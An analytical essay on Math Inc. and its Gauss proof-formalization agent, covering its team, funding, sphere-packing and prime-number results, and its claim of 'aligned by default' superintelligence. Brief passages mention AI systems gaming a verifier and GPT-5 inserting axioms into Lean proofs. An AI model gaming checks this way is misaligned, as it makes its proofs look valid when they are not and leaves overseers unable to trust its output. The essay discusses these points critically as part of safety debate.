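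Jason Rute found the company's publications hard to reconcile, because the blog post read as if Trinity had started from the paper alone. Eric Wieser replied that the presenters had said the blueprint was human-written and that they extended it when the AI couldn't prove certain lemmas. Wieser had the impression that they had done little of this. He didn't think the additions detracted from the result, because people who run ordinary formalization projects also add detail when their contributors need it.

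The plan may have been less detailed than most blueprints. As Kevin Buzzard understood it, someone named Jared, presumably the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman, had broken the proof into statements and listed which earlier statements each one used, but had not supplied the proofs, which left Trinity a good deal to do. The plan also went beyond the original paper, since Mehta noticed that one of its lemmas did not appear there in any form. Srinivas's question has only a partial answer because it remains unclear how often people revised the plan.

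The theorem itself held up when checked. Martin Dvořák compiled the code and found that it relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Mehta and a collaborator had started to formalize related material before any AI took part, so they had their own definitions to compare with Trinity's. Mehta used Lean to show that Trinity's definition of rad agreed with Mathlib's for positive numbers, and that its set of exceptions matched theirs. He then derived a human-written version of the theorem from Trinity's proof. This is a strong safeguard against misformalization. Mehta was not an outsider, since he had given the talk, but anyone can download the files and repeat the checks.

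Nobody had cleaned up the code before publication. It contained unused assumptions and overly long lines, and Mehta called the proof a "monster". Rute thought the result quite impressive at first glance but guessed that the method was far too expensive for an ordinary user.

### The start of Math Inc.

Math Inc. made its public debut on 11 September 2025, three months after the Trinity announcement. Its incorporation date is unconfirmed. The closest published date comes from Scientific American, which reported that Auguste Poiroux helped launch the company in the late summer of 2025. Szegedy's title at the time fits a late start. In a TWIML AI interview released on 2 September, the host introduced him as chief scientist of Morph Labs, and the episode notes linked to Morph's website and the abc result.

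Electric Sheep seems to imply an earlier founding, because it lists the June 2025 abc proof among the things Gauss had done "since the founding of Math Inc last year". But Morph Labs published that proof under its own name and credited Trinity. The essay probably counts the older system's work as the new company's.

The notes to The Flip Side describe Math Inc. as a spin-out from Morph Labs, and Han, the founder of Morph Labs, became Math Inc.'s chief executive. Morph also supplied computing power. According to AI Engineer's *Morph Labs*, the two companies together developed "Trinity environments" for Gauss, which ran thousands of agents at once, each with its own copy of Lean, and used several terabytes of memory. Trinity had earlier been the name of Gauss's predecessor, a system that wrote proofs. Whether Morph Labs owns part of Math Inc. is unconfirmed.

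### The early team

Han had worked on machine-checked proof since graduate school. He earned his doctorate at the University of Pittsburgh under Thomas Hales, who led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. He and Floris van Doorn formalized in Lean a proof that the continuum hypothesis is independent of the usual axioms of mathematics, meaning that it can be neither proved nor refuted from them. The hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers.

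At OpenAI, Han worked on language models that suggest proof steps for a proof checker to test. He co-developed proof artifact co-training, a method that draws extra training examples from the internal structure of existing formal proofs. In Lean experiments, it raised the share of theorems proved from about 32% to 48%. He also helped create miniF2F, the benchmark that Szegedy and his co-authors used in their 2022 autoformalization paper.

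Jared Duker Lichtman came from pure mathematics. Dahme's *Why We Invested in Math Inc* describes him as a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford who earned a doctorate at Oxford under the Fields medalist James Maynard. Lichtman is best known for proving Paul Erdős's conjecture about primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no member divides another. Erdős conjectured that the sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over such a set is largest for the set of all primes.

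Poiroux was a doctoral student at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL) and had been working on much the same problem there. EPFL's *AI for Math* describes a project in which Poiroux and others build open-source tools that use blueprints to translate whole mathematical documents into Lean. The university conceived the project in early 2025, before Math Inc. existed.

Electric Sheep also names Alex Gu, a researcher from a leading AI laboratory; the mathematician Cameron Freer; and Dean Cureton, one of the young builders the company calls "math engineers". Dahme also mentions, without naming them, specialists in verifying distributed systems and C programs. Those skills have little to do with number theory, but they fit the market the investors have in mind.

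Sources agree less on who founded Math Inc. than on who works there. AI Engineer's profile calls Han a co-founder, and The Flip Side calls Szegedy the founder. Scientific American says Poiroux "helped launch" the company. Both investors' essays present Lichtman as a leading member of the team but do not call him a founder.

### Public and private money

On 30 April 2025, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) opened a programme for using AI to speed up mathematical research, announced in *Exponentiating Mathematics (expMath)* (2025). In *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026), Math Inc. thanked the programme for its support but did not give an amount. Further details rest on the word of Harrison Dahme, whose firm Hack VC invested in the company. He reports early work with the research organizations Galois and RAND, and a DARPA agreement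 of a type that avoids much of the usual procurement process.

VCBacked's *Math* (2026), an entry in a company database, gives the only published total for private funding, $15 million. It dates the latest round, a seed round, to March 2026 and names Torch Capital, Robot Ventures and Chapter One as investors. The list leaves out Hack VC, so the total may be too low. Robot Ventures wrote that it was "doubling down", which suggests that it had invested before.

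Robot Ventures and Hack VC both expect most of the money to come from verifying software. They argue that as AI writes more code than people can review, someone will have to prove that the important parts are correct. Hack VC has seen how costly unverified code can be because it invests in cryptocurrency businesses, where one bug can irreversibly lose millions of dollars.

Dahme compares Math Inc. with Cadence, whose software checks chip designs before manufacture, but acknowledges the comparison's weakness. Chip makers have to verify their designs because they can't fix an error in a chip after it is made. Most software companies can release a program with bugs and repair it later, and no general rule requires them to prove anything. Dahme calls the expectation that this will change "the central bet". The enthusiasm in the Robot Ventures essay deserves some skepticism because Han and Lichtman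 helped write it.

### Szegedy's place in the company

In December 2025 The Flip Side introduced Szegedy as both chief scientist of Morph Labs and founder of Math Inc. The interview covers the company's team and his approach to hiring, which suggests that he was closely involved. On 4 May 2026 the hosts of The Information Bottleneck described him as "now at Math Inc" and gave no title. The two investors' essays, both online by June 2026, do not mention him. Szegedy is one of the best-known people ever connected with the company, and investors like to advertise such names, so the omission is unlikely to be an oversight.

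By May 2026 another company, AletheAI, listed Szegedy on its *Leadership* page as co-founder and chief executive, with Michael R. Douglas as co-founder and chief scientist. Douglas is a theoretical physicist known for work on string theory who spent eight years at the investment firm Renaissance Technologies and now studies machine learning for mathematical research at Harvard. Szegedy's biography on the page presents autoformalization as a path to trustworthy AI, so his aim seems unchanged. It covers his years at Google but leaves out xAI, Morph Labs and Math Inc.

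Szegedy most likely helped found Math Inc. in 2025 and left, or stepped back, in the first half of 2026 to run AletheAI. The podcast released in May was perhaps recorded some weeks earlier, or he may have held both posts for a time, as he had at Morph Labs and Math Inc. the previous December. AletheAI's own website is the only evidence for the new position, and a departure from Math Inc. is unconfirmed.

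## What Math Inc. promised and what its first results showed

Whatever Szegedy's present role, Math Inc.'s plan is close to the one he published in 2020, in which an AI system learns to translate and prove mathematics at the same time. The company also claims that this approach leads to a superintelligence people can trust.

### From a library of proofs to "aligned by default"

*A new dawn*, Math Inc.'s vision statement, proposes a library of checked mathematics at least a hundred times larger than Mathlib, which the company estimates holds the equivalent of fifty textbooks. Agents would train on the checked proofs and add new results, as well as new definitions that shorten or unify existing material. The company's model for this is Alexander Grothendieck, whose definitions reorganized much of algebra and geometry in the 1960s. A contribution would count for more if many other results depended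 on it.

Nobody has mastered all of mathematics for about a century, so the company expects agents trained on the whole library to find connections that people miss. The agents would then move on to software, because a program's behaviour can also be stated and proved, and then to chips, proteins and simulated cells. The company's slogan is "Solve math, solve everything", and the last stage of the plan is "superintelligence aligned by default".

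The step from mathematics to software is plausible, since some industries already verify critical programs. The step to alignment is much less plausible. A proof guarantees that a program meets its specification, but someone has to write the specification. Suppose a bank proves that its payment program never changes the total amount in all accounts. A program that sends every payment to the wrong person would also meet that specification, and so would one that ignores payments. The bank can add the missing requirements because people agree on what a payment is. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good outcome for humanity, and people disagree about what it should contain.

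Math Inc.'s partial answer is to require every solution to pass both verification, a check against the formal specification, and validation, which it describes as "conformance to informal task constraints". This is the right distinction, but validation lacks the guarantee of verification because Lean can't check an informal constraint. A person or another AI has to judge, and either can be wrong. The company says its systems will validate themselves in a "guaranteed manner" but offers no method for doing so.

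Other advocates of proof-based safety are more explicit about what a proof needs. The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal, co-written by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among others, has three parts, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Guaranteed Safe AI*. A world model predicts an AI system's effects, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the predictions against the specification. Any proof is therefore about the world model, and a harm the model leaves out can still happen. In *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark proposes using the most powerful neural networks to write verified software containing what they have learned, then running that software instead of deploying the networks. This avoids having to prove anything about a huge network, but it depends on his conjecture that smarter networks can put a larger share of their knowledge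 into code, and the software still needs a specification.

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, used to be one of this agenda's leading advocates and is now a critic of it. He worked on Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), he explains why he has moved away from formal verification as the main route to safety. He no longer thinks the world will coordinate on using AI safely. He now thinks the important question is whether AI systems can recognize what is good and resist training that rewards them for gaming a verifier. He still considers proof tools essential. His objection would apply even if someone solved the specification problem, because a safe method protects little if the developers of the most dangerous systems don't use it.

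Szegedy told TWIML AI in 2025 that formal reasoning offers a robust path to AI safety. He does not seem to have answered the specification objection in print. In 2026 he and the hosts of The Information Bottleneck discussed whether alignment can be formally verified, and the hosts report that he distrusts humanity more than AI. If people are the greater danger, proofs offer limited protection, because a program can be proven to meet a harmful specification.

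### The strong prime number theorem

Math Inc. announced Gauss in September 2025 together with its first result, a formal proof of the strong prime number theorem. The ordinary theorem says that the number of primes up to *x* is close to *x*/log *x*, in the sense that the ratio of the two approaches 1. For *x* = 1,000,000 the formula gives about 72,382, and the true number is 78,498. The strong version limits the error. Let *ψ*(*x*) be the sum of log *p* over all powers of primes *p* up to *x*. Then there are positive constants *c* and *C* such that, for all large enough *x*,

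|*ψ*(*x*) − *x*| ≤ *C x* exp(−*c*√(log *x*)).

The proof came to about 25,000 lines of Lean, with roughly 1,100 theorems and definitions. Math Inc. said the work took three weeks, although the figure in the notes to Szegedy's 2026 interview is two. The company contrasted this with a human project led by Alex Kontorovich and Terence Tao, which had not reached the same theorem after 18 months.

That comparison was unfair. In the Lean forum thread on the announcement, Poiroux explained that Gauss had generated four files, on complex analysis and the Riemann zeta function, while three others, including the one with the final theorem, were adapted from the human project's code. Jason Rute pointed out in the same thread that many participants in the human project had joined to learn Lean. Experts had also formalized the ordinary theorem before, probably in less time.

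The 18 months also overstate the work involved, because volunteers gave the project a few hours at weekends, as Kontorovich recalls in Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Workshop participants then worked eight hours a day for five days and finished the remaining goals for a formal proof of the prime number theorem. Full-time work by people who know Lean would have been a better baseline, and three weeks would look less dramatic by comparison.

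Forum members also wanted to know how much of the thinking humans had done. Math Inc. describes the human contribution on its project page as "targeted human scaffolding and review". Adam Topaz thought the blueprint was much more detailed than that description suggests, since most of its lemmas would be unstated steps in an ordinary proof. Poiroux agreed that it was dense and said that one statement about an antiderivative had needed a network of smaller lemmas. He added that Gauss improved during the project and could handle larger gaps near the end. He also said that his team had checked the critical statements by hand and had not trained Gauss on the human project.

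The lack of new concepts is a bigger problem for the company's plan. Rute counted about thirty definitions, all basic. Filippo Nuccio searched the code for structures and classes, which Lean users write to package a mathematical object with its properties, and found none. David Renshaw ran a tool that quickly found duplicate lemmas. In its vision statement, the company calls for agents that extend mathematics and also compress it with better definitions, but this proof was evidence only of the first ability. Wrenna Robson called the design so poor that the code was nearly useless in itself, though she thought better training could fix that. Kontorovich's first reaction, that the proof was a great achievement with many caveats, was probably the fairest.

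### Sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions

Gauss's next large project, on the sphere packing problem, was harder. The problem is to find how much of space equal balls can fill without overlapping. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska proved that in eight dimensions the densest arrangement centres the balls on the points of the *E*₈ lattice. The coordinates of such a point are either all whole numbers or all halfway between whole numbers, and their sum is even. The balls fill π⁴/384 of the space, or about 25.4%.

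Showing that nothing does better requires an upper bound. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had found one in 2003 that works with any suitable smooth function *f*. The function must be zero or negative at every distance of 1 or more from the origin, and its Fourier transform *f̂*, which describes it as a combination of waves, must never be negative. In that case no packing can have a density above

*f*(0)/*f̂*(0) × (volume of a ball of radius ½).

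In eight dimensions that volume is π⁴/6144, so a function with *f*(0)/*f̂*(0) = 16 gives exactly π⁴/384. Viazovska's achievement was to construct one.

She and Sidharth Hariharan began to formalize the proof in March 2024. According to *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), the team had written a blueprint and about 20,000 lines of Lean before Gauss finished the job. This work included the definitions, the statement of the main theorem and much of the theory of modular forms, the highly symmetric functions that the construction uses. Several proofs were still missing. For example, the team had not yet proved either that the Fourier transform leaves one of the special function's two parts unchanged or that it reverses the sign of the other. Those proofs shift paths of integration in the complex plane, and the paths touch the real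 line, where the functions involved are undefined.

Gauss took five days to prove these facts and everything else that remained. The code grew to about 80,000 lines, and a clean-up reduced it to 60,000. People had written the main theorem's statement and definitions, so the risk of misformalization was small.

For dimension 24, Poiroux told Scientific American, "we only gave Gauss the paper, nothing else". The resulting proof was about 120,000 lines long. Math Inc. says it took two weeks and that Gauss searched the literature on its own when needed. This is much stronger evidence of autonomy than the formalization of the prime number theorem. But the 24-dimensional proof builds on the 8-dimensional one, so Gauss probably had the human team's definitions to work with.

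Dahme, whose firm invested in the company, writes that Gauss formalized both results "with no humans in the loop". This is wrong for dimension 8, where Gauss worked directly from the team's code and blueprint, according to a paper that Poiroux co-wrote. It may be nearly right for dimension 24. Dahme also says that the 8-dimensional case took more than seven people six months by hand. The team had been working for almost two years, and six months was their estimate of the time remaining.

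The human team learned about this late. Hariharan told Scientific American that in autumn 2025 Math Inc. had shared proofs of smaller parts of the project, and "then the communication stopped". His team didn't know whether the company was still working on it. They had planned to base an undergraduate's thesis on part of the formalization. Poiroux replied that Math Inc. was too small to improve its system and help the project at the same time, so it chose the system and later used the 8-dimensional proof as a test. He conceded that the silence might have looked deliberate and said the company had not fully considered the consequences "in the excitement".

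Jeremy Avigad, who directs a US institute for computer-aided mathematics, is less charitable. In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), he writes that the company "went dark" and chose to work in secret, and he uses Matthew Ballard's phrase "drive-by proving". Avigad heard the story from Hariharan, so his essay is not independent evidence about the company's motives. Both sides agree that contact stopped. Poiroux's explanation is believable for a start-up a few months old, but it doesn't explain why nobody sent a short message before the final run.

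Avigad considers the formal proof "close to worthless" on its own, because nobody doubted Viazovska's theorem. He says the project's participants wanted to understand the mathematics better and build a library that others could use. They feared that if the company declared the project finished, nobody would have a reason to improve the code.

Gauss's output needed a lot of improvement. Some of its proofs ran to hundreds of lines, and it also proved that 4 = 2 + 2 and special cases of results already in Mathlib. Hariharan and colleagues found that generating the proof had been easier than cleaning it up, and in April they were still investigating how closely it followed the intended argument. This uncertainty is a limitation for Math Inc., which wants to check papers as well as theorems.

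Math Inc. then did much of what its critics asked, crediting the team in its announcement and promising to help revise the code. Work on the formalization continued, and EPFL scheduled a five-day sphere-packing hackathon for late November 2026, nine months after Gauss finished the proof.

### How the forecasts turned out

At its launch in September 2025, Math Inc. aimed to increase the total amount of formal code by a factor of 100 to 1,000 within twelve months. A hundredfold increase on Mathlib alone would have meant about 200 million lines, but Mathlib had only 2.5 million in October 2026. Math Inc.'s largest published project, sphere packing, has about 200,000 lines, including the human team's share. The biggest addition came from Anthropic, whose formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has about 13 million. The published code falls far short of the target, though nobody seems to have counted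 all the formal code in the world, and companies may hold a great deal that they haven't published.

Line count is a poor measure of progress. The sphere-packing code peaked at 500,000 lines, and Gauss later removed more than half of them without losing the theorems. Dahme's essay presents the growth from 3,500 lines to 25,000 and then 200,000 as a sign of rapidly increasing ability. Some of that growth surely does reflect greater ability, but an agent that repeats itself also produces longer code.

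Szegedy's own forecast, that AI would reach the level of a superhuman mathematician by 2026, has done better. He had a bet on it with François Chollet, one of his co-authors on the 2016 premise selection paper. Neither appears to have published the terms or a settlement, so the outcome depends on what "superhuman" means.

Szegedy was right about AI if the standard is solving problems that defeated the best mathematicians. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had used an AI model to obtain a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture says that a polynomial map can always be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. The new map's determinant is always −2, but the map sends three different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. Kevin Buzzard connected the result to the "supermathematician" that Szegedy had warned about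 some five years earlier. OpenAI then published ten advances on long-standing problems and estimated that the computation needed to find the solutions would cost about $2,000 (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). Another OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can break down, which solved the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Scientific American, *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*).

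A sceptic could argue that the bet requires an AI that creates theories as Grothendieck did, and by that standard Chollet still has a case. The Algorithmic Bridge cites the AI researcher Noam Brown's caveat that AI is not yet building new branches of mathematics. Akhil Mathew, who suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, complained that such results give the "how" without the "why".

The way this happened is awkward for Math Inc. In May 2026 Szegedy discussed what was still missing for a superhuman mathematician, and the episode notes list better verification and a much larger library of formalized mathematics. The breakthroughs began about two months later, when Mathlib had not grown anywhere near a hundredfold. Formal proofs may have helped to train the models involved, but AI evidently did not need all of mathematics to be formalized before it could solve famous problems.

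### Competition from general-purpose models

When Gauss appeared, Rute thought its approach would not scale to Fermat's Last Theorem, which needs many new definitions. He joked that Jared Duker Lichtman would first have to learn the proof. A year later Anthropic had a complete formalization, written by a team of agents in just under two weeks. They used a general-purpose model and about six billion tokens, the word fragments that such models produce. The agents kept a plain-language description of each theorem so that others could find and reuse it. They also adapted 106 files from earlier human projects. A separate program confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement of it.

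A week later, Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, said the feat "hardly caused a stir". It added that people no longer need to write Lean code themselves, just as they no longer need to write Python.

This undercuts one of the main arguments for investing in Math Inc. In an essay online by June 2026, Dahme had written that the company's peers "simply do not have" its ability to run for days on enormous formalizations. Anthropic published its proof that September. In October, Axiom Math announced its formalization of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, had completed the formalization in 24 days. Axiom is also a specialist company, so a small firm can still compete on the largest projects.

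Gauss may also depend on the companies it competes with. Rute wondered in 2025 whether Math Inc. was training a model at all or had built a system of agents around existing ones. Ballard noticed that Szegedy had talked on a podcast about GPT-5's tendency to insert axioms into Lean code, and he doubted this was a coincidence. Math Inc. has not publicly settled the question. If Gauss runs on other companies' models, it improves when those models improve, but its rivals can buy the same models or, like Anthropic, make their own.

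After the sphere-packing result, Math Inc. wrote that the harder challenge was to organize, integrate and maintain formal proofs, and the months of clean-up support this. The company has also released *Open Gauss*, a tool that lets Lean users direct several agents at once. For the software customers its investors have in mind, much of the difficulty is deciding what a program should do and stating it correctly. That skill becomes more valuable as proofs become easier to produce, but Math Inc.'s published results, which are all in pure mathematics, offer little evidence that it is better at this than anyone else.
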